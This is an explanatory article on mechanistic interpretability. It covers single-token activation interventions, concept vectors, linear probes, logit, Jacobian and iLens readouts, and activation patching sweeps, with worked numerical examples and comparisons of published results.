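# Locating and editing concepts in language models by intervening on a single token

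## What an intervention on one token changes

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers before it predicts the next word. To find where the model represents a concept, such as a city or the harmfulness of a request, researchers can change some of those numbers at one point, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. They call this change an intervention. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. A common small intervention alters the model's activity at one token and one layer. The model's architecture determines how far the change can spread.

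### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

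The model represents the token at each position in the sequence as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its result to them, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Information therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation.

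Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention moves information between positions: it takes a weighted mixture of what the vectors at several positions contain and adds the result to the vector at the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Write h(t, l) for the residual stream at position t after layer l. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, slightly simplified, each layer computes

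h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where a(t, l) is the attention contribution, which depends on h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1) and so on up to h(t, l−1), and m(t, l) is the MLP contribution, which depends on h(t, l−1) + a(t, l). After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (the softmax) turns them into probabilities. The model does this at every position, but the next word of the text comes from the final one.

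### Where a change can spread

The inputs to a(t, l) stop at position t. This restriction, causal masking, means that no position ever receives information from a later one.

Suppose a researcher changes only h(t, l). The other vectors at layer l and below stay the same, because none of them takes h(t, l) as an input. At layer l+1, the vector at position t changes because the formula includes h(t, l) in the sum. The vectors at later positions may also change, because attention at those positions has access to h(t, l). The same reasoning applies at every layer above. The vectors at positions before t do not change at any layer.

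If each word in the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" is one token, a 12-layer model produces 60 activations, one per token at each layer. Editing the vector at "Tower" after layer 5 can change 21 of them, those at positions 3 to 5 in layers 6 to 12. The activations at "The" and "Eiffel" do not change at any layer.

The edit can alter only these 21 activations, and how much each one changes depends on the weights and the prompt. If attention at "in" puts almost no weight on "Tower", for example, the edit may barely change the activations at "in". An edit at "Tower" can influence the next word only if attention in a later layer carries the difference to the final position. No layer follows layer 12, so replacing the vector at "Tower" after that layer would not change the model's prediction of the next word, whatever the new vector was.

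The edit can also affect the words that the model generates afterwards, because they occupy later positions. It can do so indirectly if it changes the first generated word, since that word becomes part of the input and may be enough on its own to change the rest of the text.

### Two meanings of "single token"

Papers on this subject use "token" to mean a position in the sequence or an item in the vocabulary, so "intervening on a single token" can refer to either.

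A *token position* is one place in the input, with its own activation at every layer. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate an edit at one position with two prompts about landmarks. The model normally completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user takes the layer-20 activation vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and uses it to replace the whole layer-20 vector at one position in the Colosseum run. The model then predicts "Paris".

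A *vocabulary token* is one entry in the model's fixed list of tokens, and it may have its own direction in the residual stream. One method for finding these directions, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives one per vocabulary token at each layer. It reads an activation by its average first-order effect on present and future output tokens. In Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". They ran the prompt again, exchanging the Soccer direction for the Rugby direction and leaving the rest of each activation unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". This edit used the directions of two vocabulary tokens, but the researchers applied it at *all* token positions.

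The position determines where an edit happens, and the vocabulary token determines what it adds or removes, so an experimenter can choose them independently. For example, an experimenter can add the Rugby direction at just one position in a text that never mentions rugby. The distinction also matters for names that the tokenizer splits. Llama splits "Colosseum" across four positions, so the experimenter must choose among them, and no single vocabulary entry has a direction that represents the building.

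### Concept vectors and the linear representation hypothesis

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept broadly as a reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. A concept vector is a direction in the residual stream that researchers take to represent such a concept. Projecting an activation onto the vector measures how much of the concept is present, and adding or subtracting the vector should make the model behave as if more or less of the concept were present.

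Both uses rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. An early motivation came from word vectors, where the vector for "queen" is roughly the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female step. The evidence from such analogies depended on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GloVe word vectors solved 75% of them on earlier tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark.

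The hypothesis has a strong form, that all concepts are linear directions, and a weak form, that some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis, because success with one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models. They also point out that the best-known theoretical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer before the unembedding, while many interventions target earlier layers.

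The result can also depend on the choice of concept. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear classifiers on the activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers trained the classifiers to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. Someone who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

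Most papers the survey classifies assume linearity to justify their tools. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. A concept vector is a guess about how one model represents a concept at one layer, and the experimenter still has to test it.

Even where the guess is good, adding one concept can change the measured amount of another. Models probably represent more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles. If two concept vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.2, adding 10 units of the first also raises the measured amount of the second by 2. Directions may also drift from layer to layer, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, so a vector from layer 10 may fit poorly at layer 20.

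### Building a concept vector from two averages

The simplest recipe takes the difference between two means. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, explain it with the concept of harm. The researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, runs the model on each, and records the activation at a fixed layer and a fixed position, here the last token of the prompt. With μ₁ for the average activation over the harmful prompts and μ₀ for the average over the harmless ones, the concept vector is

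v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The division by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1.

A two-dimensional residual stream is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 5), with mean (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful mean projects onto v at 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and the harmless mean at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A new prompt with the activation (4, 3) projects at 4.8, slightly closer to the harmful mean than to the harmless one.

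A concept can also be isolated without an opposite category to compare it with. The Anthropic researchers recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the mean activation for 100 other concepts. This removes what the prompts have in common, such as being English requests for information, and leaves what is specific to the concept.

However, the subtraction removes nothing else. If most of the harmful prompts use role-play and most of the harmless ones are direct questions, the vector will point partly towards role-play. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same contamination by factors that happen to co-occur with the concept in the data. Cleaner data would fix this problem, but not a second one that Karlekar and colleagues raise. The model may represent the concept differently in two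 kinds of prompt, so a vector from one kind may fail on the other.

### Patching, steering and weight editing

*Activation patching* replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, as in the Eiffel Tower example. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that the choice of prompts controls what a patch tests. A patch from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" tests for the landmark, since both prompts are English statements about a location. A patch from the Italian version of the Colosseum prompt into the English one tests for the language.

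*Steering* adds a multiple of a concept vector to an activation, or subtracts it, without needing a second run during the edit. It changes the activation along one chosen direction, whereas a patch brings in everything that differs between two prompts.

*Weight editing* changes the model's parameters. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, modifies one MLP matrix so that the model places, for example, the Space Needle in Paris. A change to the weights affects all later prompts, while a change to an activation lasts only while the experimenter applies it. This section covers the first two methods, which leave the weights unchanged.

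The approach goes back to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for tracing an effect through intermediate steps. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to the neurons and attention heads through which a word like "nurse" makes a model more likely to predict "she". *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used interchange interventions, which move an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose a network that adds three numbers holds the sum of the first two at some location. Moving that location's activation from a run on 4, 5, 6 into a run on 1, 2, 3 should then produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores one activation at a time.

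### Logit difference

Researchers usually compare an edited run with a clean run, which has no intervention, by measuring the logit difference in each. The logit difference is the model's score for one answer minus its score for a competing answer.

Suppose that in the clean run on the Colosseum prompt, "Paris" has a logit of 11 and "Rome" has a logit of 14, so the logit difference, Paris minus Rome, is −3. After the patch, "Paris" has 13 and "Rome" has 12, so the difference is +1, a change of 4. The exponential of the logit difference is the probability of "Paris" divided by the probability of "Rome". "Rome" was therefore about 20 times as probable as "Paris" before the patch, and "Paris" is about 2.7 times as probable as "Rome" after it.

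Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. An edit that raises both cities' logits equally, perhaps by making any place name more likely, leaves the difference unchanged. The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and each output adds a roughly separate amount to the logit difference. Probabilities change less evenly, since adding 2 to one logit may raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

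The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises when the original answer's score falls, even if the new answer's score stays the same. If the patch had left "Paris" at 11 and lowered "Rome" to 10, the difference would again have been +1. An edit that merely damages the model can have this effect, since the original answer starts with the highest score and can fall furthest. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the individual answers too.

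## Reading a concept from one token's activation at each layer

Before researchers change an activation, they usually want to know at which layers it carries the concept. They choose one token position and apply the same reading method, or readout, to its activation after each layer. This layer sweep gives a layer profile, with one score per layer.

In a sweep across layers, "single token" refers to the token position whose activation is read. Most readouts give their result as a ranking of the tokens in the model's vocabulary.

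### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier for one concept. The researcher collects labelled prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones, and records the activation h at the chosen position and layer. The next step is to fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

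The harm vector built earlier from two means, v = (0.6, 0.8), also works as a probe, with w = v. The means project onto it at 7 and 2, so a natural threshold is their midpoint, 4.5, which gives b = −4.5. The new prompt in that example projects at 4.8, so p is σ(0.3), or about 0.57, barely on the harmful side.

The researcher fits a separate probe at each layer and measures its accuracy on held-out prompts. These accuracies form the layer profile. High accuracy on the training prompts is little evidence that the layer encodes the concept, because a linear classifier in d dimensions can separate almost any d + 1 points, whatever their labels. For example, with 4,096-dimensional activations and 4,000 training prompts, a probe could reach 100% training accuracy on random labels.

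The choice of prompts also affects what a probe detects. The Anthropic researchers who introduced the J-lens also built probes for concepts that a prompt implies without naming, such as the spider in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". For each concept, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different cues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. Varying the cues makes the probe less likely to detect a phrase like "spins webs" instead of the concept of a spider.

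A probe can find only a concept that someone has chosen and labelled in advance. Lens methods need no labels because they rank every token in the vocabulary.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes one activation from layer l and treats it as if no layers remained:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies after its last layer, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. This method has no parameters to fit. The layer profile records, at each layer, either the rank or probability of a chosen vocabulary token or the top few tokens.

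The logit lens can mislead because a direction in a middle layer may not mean the same thing as it does in the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes logit-lens readouts as unreliable in early layers and biased towards some tokens, and notes that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens is meant to correct the mismatch by adding a linear map and a constant term for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction. This improves the prediction but can hide the steps before it. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was "Mars", the Anthropic researchers found that the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but only in the upper layers. Below 58% of the depth, it produced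 fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens also ends with the model's own unembedding. Before that step it applies a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers transform a small change in the activation:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The fraction in the first line is a Jacobian, a square matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector at position t′ changes with coordinate j of the activation at position t. E is the average over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. If J_l is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

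A two-dimensional example, without the normalisation, shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Let the output directions for "Mars" and "red" be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the activation h_l be (0.5, 2). The logit lens scores "Mars" at 0.5 and "red" at 2. Suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two coordinates. Then J_l h_l is (2, 0.5), and the J-lens scores "Mars" at 2 and "red" at 0.5. If these were the only two tokens, the J-lens would give "Mars" a probability of 82%.

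Averaging the Jacobian over prompts separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a single prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts. It also raises "eight" by 4, but only in the one prompt about legs. The Jacobian from that prompt alone would rank "eight" above "spider", while the average over all ten gives "spider" 1 and "eight" 0.4.

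Averaging over later positions matters because a model often computes information before the position where it is used. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves basketball at the position of "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. A lens that includes effects on later words can detect this. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

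Anthropic fitted its lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on as few as 10 sequences found hidden concepts better than both other lenses. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of the method, reports that fitting a lens for GPT-2 medium on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one L4 graphics processor. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models.

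One fixed matrix cannot reproduce everything that dozens of nonlinear layers do. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when it comes close. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best least-squares fit from the activation h to the average later final-layer vector y:

E[Jacobian] = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

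Activations are not exactly Gaussian, and the best linear fit misses curvature. Both errors were smaller in the layers of Qwen3-8B closer to the output, which would explain why J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. When they kept only the strongest 20%, their score for recovering hidden concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1.

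### What a J-lens profile looks like

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the profile has three bands. Up to about 38% of the depth, the top tokens are mostly noise. From there to about 92%, they often name concepts the model is working with, and in the last few layers they switch to the next word of the output. *Towards Surfacing Model Algorithms with Meta-Tokens* describes a similar middle band in Qwen 3.6-27B, from about 30% to 90%.

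One experiment shows the bands at a single token position. The Anthropic researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and used the lens to read the activation at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". In the intermediate layers, the top tokens included "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. In the final layers, the lens gave "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying.

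Arithmetic gives a profile that is easier to check because the order of the steps is known. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and read the activation at its final position. The model has to compute 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49, and it answered correctly. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

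None of the three numbers appeared in the readout through roughly the first third of the model. They then rose together and separated at about 71% of the depth. The number 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. The researchers sampled 25 layers, so eight points is a gap of two samples. Nanda finds the ordering compelling but notes that this sampling makes it hard to say how sharp the divisions are. Activation patching also gave evidence for divisions at the same depths as the J-lens.

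The example works partly because each of these numbers is one vocabulary token. When the tokenizer splits a word, the J-lens shows only fragments, such as "black" and "ext" in a transcript about blackmail, or at best "phot" where the hidden concept was photosynthesis. Anthropic's experimental "template lens" avoids this problem by averaging activations from passages that stop just before a chosen word, but someone must choose the words in advance.

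### Decoding with the model's own layers

Patchscopes replaces the linear map with the model itself. The researcher copies the activation into one position of a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. The second prompt might repeat several words and end with a placeholder, so that the model's most likely next word describes what was copied into the placeholder. Repeating this with the activation from each layer gives the layer profile.

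The copied activation passes through real layers, including the nonlinear steps that a lens leaves out. But attention also brings in information from the second prompt. The result depends on that prompt's wording, on where the researcher inserts the activation, and on any words the model has already generated. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct answer may therefore come partly from something other than the copied activation.

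Their method, iLens, needs no second prompt. It runs the remaining layers on the chosen activation and blocks attention to every other position. Normally the attention weights over the available positions add up to 1. iLens sets the scores of all other positions to minus infinity, so their weights become 0 and the weight of the current position becomes exactly 1. Starting with v = h_l,t, each remaining layer computes, with the normalisation left out,

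u = v + c · Attention(v)

new v = u + c · MLP(u)

After the last layer, the usual normalisation and unembedding rank the vocabulary. Two prompts with the same activation at this position and layer would give the same readout, even if the rest of their text was very different.

The factor c is 1 for the first 80% of the model's depth and then falls linearly to 0.01. The last layers push the vector towards the next word, so weakening them leaves more of the intermediate concept in the result.

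Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared the readouts by Pass@10, which counts a concept as found if one of its vocabulary tokens is among the top ten. They averaged this over the layers, so a score of 50% could mean that a method finds every concept in half the layers or half the concepts in every layer.

The largest gains were on images. A vision-language model represents an image as a sequence of tokens, each covering a patch. The researchers looked for an object's shape, colour or name at the patches that showed it. On Qwen3-VL-8B, iLens averaged 54.66% across five such tasks, compared with 25.12% for Patchscopes, the next best method. A hit at any of an object's patches counted, so the visual score does not strictly come from one token position.

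The text tests had five tasks with 50 examples each. They included finding the intended word behind a typo, the unspoken middle step of a factual question, and a partial result in arithmetic. Across 18 language models iLens averaged 24.5% and the J-lens 16.8%. The averages for individual models vary more:

| Model | Logit lens | J-lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.2% | 23.2% | 23.9% | 25.9% |
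| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.6% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 9.4% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 23.0% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| OLMo3-7B | 16.3% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 28.2% |

Much of Patchscopes' average score comes from arithmetic, where it scored 62.0%, 62.0% and 61.9% on the three Qwen models. These models range from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so such similar scores would be odd if the readout depended only on the activation. The second prompt may supply part of the answer. On the factual questions, the J-lens beat the logit lens in all five models and iLens in two. But the logit lens had a higher average over all tasks than the J-lens in three of the five. In Anthropic's own tests on Claude, the J-lens had led on every set of prompts.

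iLens also finds concepts earlier. On text, they first appeared at 54% of the depth on average, compared with 70% for the logit lens. This does not mean that the model had already formed them there. An activation might contain only "fourth planet from the Sun", and the remaining layers could turn that into "Mars" during the readout. An early iLens result shows that the layers above can reach the concept from this activation without further context.

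Even so, the image results are relevant to a question the Anthropic researchers left open: whether early layers contain nothing readable or the J-lens misses what is there. At least for images, early activations contain much that linear readouts miss.

### The J-lens on GPT-2

An independent replication tested the J-lens on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small with 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium with 355 million. For 60 prompts outside the fitting data, the experimenter recorded how highly the J-lens and the logit lens each ranked the token that the model predicted next. The J-lens beat the logit lens at none of the 11 layers in GPT-2 small and at 1 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, by a single place.

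The first lens used only 30 fitting sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. The small sample is probably not the main reason for the failure, because refitting on 150 sequences changed almost nothing. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence helped much more, improving the J-lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but this was still far behind the logit lens.

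The metric better explains the result. It scores a lens on how well it recovers the next token, and in Anthropic's earlier tests on Claude, the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at this, although it was the best at finding hidden concepts. But the replication also scored the lenses on tokens further ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage. It did worse there too, by 8 to 9 nats on GPT-2 small, where 8 nats is a factor of about 3,000 in probability.

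*Anthropic's J-Lens* reports the same weakness in GPT-2 medium on next-token prediction and traces it to a few dominant directions in the Jacobian, which give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J_l improved the result at every layer. The identity matrix alone gives the logit lens, so the correction blends the two methods, and some improvement was expected even if the Jacobian added nothing. At layer 12 the corrected lens also scored higher than the logit lens (0.294 vs. 0.275), which suggests that the Jacobian does add something, but this result comes from one small model and few samples.

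### How common words distort the ranks

A token can also rank high for reasons unrelated to the activation. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed vector just before the unembedding, and both lenses reuse this step, so each token's score gets its own fixed bonus or penalty. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 small the bonus rises with the word's frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Suppose an activation gives "Rome" a score of 3 and "the" a score of 1. If the bonus is 0 for "Rome" and 4 for "the", then "the" ranks first, with 5 to 3.

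Common tokens are also often the correct answer in a next-token test. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the ten most frequent tokens make up about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions on Wikipedia text. A readout that ignored the activation and always listed those ten tokens would include the model's prediction about a third of the time.

Something similar happened in the GPT-2 replication. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever ranked first across the 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The experimenter also subtracted the constant bonus from the original lenses. At the lowest layer, the logit lens fell from rank 43 to 910 and the J-lens from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The J-lens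 still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so word frequency had improved both lenses' ranks but had not determined which lens did better.

Token frequency can mislead researchers about the model as well as about the lens. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens ranked one of the ten most common tokens first more than 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues interpret these as early guesses that the model later refines. In Claude, however, Anthropic found that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in early layers came from its constant term, which does not depend on the input. The guesses in Pythia may also come partly from the lens, although Gupta and colleagues believe their checks rule this out.

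The GPT-2 result suggests that an average Jacobian does not always improve on the logit lens, and it is a reason to avoid using an uncorrected J-lens on small models. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so it is hard to improve on there. The replication did not measure whether the J-lens can find unspoken intermediate concepts in larger models, so the result is not evidence against that use. Nanda and two co-workers reproduced several of Anthropic's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts.

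### Recoverable information and used information

A successful readout shows that a researcher can recover the concept from the activation, but the model's later layers may not use it. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens whether Claude had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing the Spanish direction with the French one changed the language Claude named, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. A probe can also classify every example correctly at a layer where moving the activation into another run has no effect.

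A readout can also miss information that the model uses. For example, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and to show others that are not there, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

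## Locating a concept by replacing one token's activation

Activation patching can test whether the model uses the information that a readout finds. Repeating the patch at every layer gives a curve showing where the model holds the information its answer depends on. The "single token" in this method is a token position. Vocabulary tokens matter only for scoring the output, as when the researcher compares "Paris" with "Rome".

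### The layer sweep, step by step

The method needs two prompts that differ in the concept under study and in as little else as possible. Researchers call one the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt, although both may be ordinary sentences. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. For one chosen position, the sweep works as follows:

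1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Store the activation at the chosen position after every layer, and record the logit difference, here "Paris" minus "Rome".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt without any intervention and record the same logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but after layer l replace the activation at the chosen position with the stored one from the same layer. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
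4. Record the logit difference of this patched run.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer, then repeat everything for many pairs of prompts and average the results.

For one pair of prompts, a 32-layer model needs 34 runs: the two unedited ones and one patched run per layer.

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across prompts, so researchers usually rescale them:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

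Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 in the patched run. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5/6 = 0.75, so the patch closed three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. A negative effect means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong answer.

The formula is unreliable when the two unedited runs give similar results. If they score 0.5 and 0.3, a trivial shift of 0.1 counts as an effect of 0.5. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) uses the same formula and avoids this problem by keeping only items for which the model answers every unedited prompt correctly.

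The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, so that each position has a counterpart in the other prompt. When that is impossible, the researcher has to match positions by their role. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by matching fixed section markers that appear in both prompts and interpolating the positions between them. If two markers are at positions 10 and 20 in one prompt and at 12 and 26 in the other, position 15 in the first prompt corresponds to position 19 in the second.

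### What the curve looks like

Suppose the clean and corrupted prompts have equal length and differ only in one token, the subject. Replacing that token's vector before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the effect is exactly 1. After the last layer, the same replacement can no longer change the output at the final position, so the effect is 0.

The curve for the final position rises instead. Both prompts end in the same token, so a patch before the first layer changes nothing. A patch after the last layer replaces the final vector with the one from the clean run, so the effect is exactly 1.

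Both curves would start and end the same way for any concept. The informative layers are those in between, where the subject's curve falls and the final position's curve rises, because attention is moving the information from the subject to the final position there. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a comparison task and places the step that reads out the answer at layer 20, because recovery at the last token increased most there, from 0.09 to 0.55.

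Repeating the sweep at every position gives a layer-by-position map. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) contains such a map for GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 15 positions. Each sentence in the task names two people and then repeats one of the names, as in "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to". The model should continue with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". Patching at that name's position had a positive effect throughout the network. The final position did not become the active site until layers 10 and 11.

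### Noising and denoising

The sweep above inserts clean activations into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary. A natural score for noising is the share of the gap that the patch removes. If the patch lowers the logit difference from +4 to +1 in the example above, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

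The two tests can disagree about the same activation. Suppose the answer depends on information at two positions, A and B, and the corrupted prompt changes both:

| How the answer depends on A and B | Restore A only (denoising) | Corrupt A only (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either one is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the first row with the phrase "Nobel Peace", which a model should complete with "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of two random words, restoring "Nobel" alone leaves a random word after it, which gives the model no basis for predicting "Prize". But corrupting "Nobel" in the intact phrase is enough to make the model lose the answer. A researcher who only denoised would wrongly conclude that the position of "Nobel" did not matter.

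Denoising can also make a layer seem responsible for computation that earlier layers did. The clean activation after layer 20 contains everything that layers 1 to 20 have added at that position, including what attention brought from other positions. Restoring it may bring back the answer even if layer 5 did all the relevant computation and the next 15 layers only passed the result along. A high point on the curve shows that the information is present at that layer, but finding where it arrived requires looking at where the curve rises.

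### How the corruption changes the map

In the best-known early sweeps, called causal tracing, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with random noise instead of using a second sentence. Their results suggested that GPT models recall facts in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much this result depended on the noise. They compiled 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and corrupted each prompt both with noise and by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They then restored MLP activations at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with a replaced subject. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replaced subject.

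They suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal computation by producing inputs unlike anything the model was trained on. One piece of evidence is that a first-layer attention head in GPT-2 small appeared to harm performance under noise in the task with the repeated name, although earlier work had found that this head helps by detecting the repetition. The amount of noise also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer.

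For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise, so noise does not always exaggerate the peak. But a result that changes this much with the corruption method is weak evidence for a single location. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) rejects the idea of a single location. Whether a peak marks the best place to edit is a separate question. Most researchers now follow Zhang and Nanda's advice and replace tokens instead of adding noise.

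Like any patch, a sweep with a replaced subject finds only information that differs between the prompts. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the sweep cannot locate the information that the answer should be a country, because that information is the same in both runs.

### How the metric changes the map

The choice of score can change the shape of the curve even when the activations are the same. The table below compares patches at two layers in the earlier example, with +4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. It assumes that only two answers are possible.

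| Logit difference after the patch | Effect in logit difference | Effect in probability | Is the top answer now correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | No |
| +2.5 | 0.75 | 0.93 | Yes |

The second patch seems to restore nearly everything when the effect is measured in probability. If only the top answer is counted, the first patch has no effect and the second has the full effect. Both measures can therefore make a gradual rise over several layers look like a sudden step at one of them. This is another reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference.

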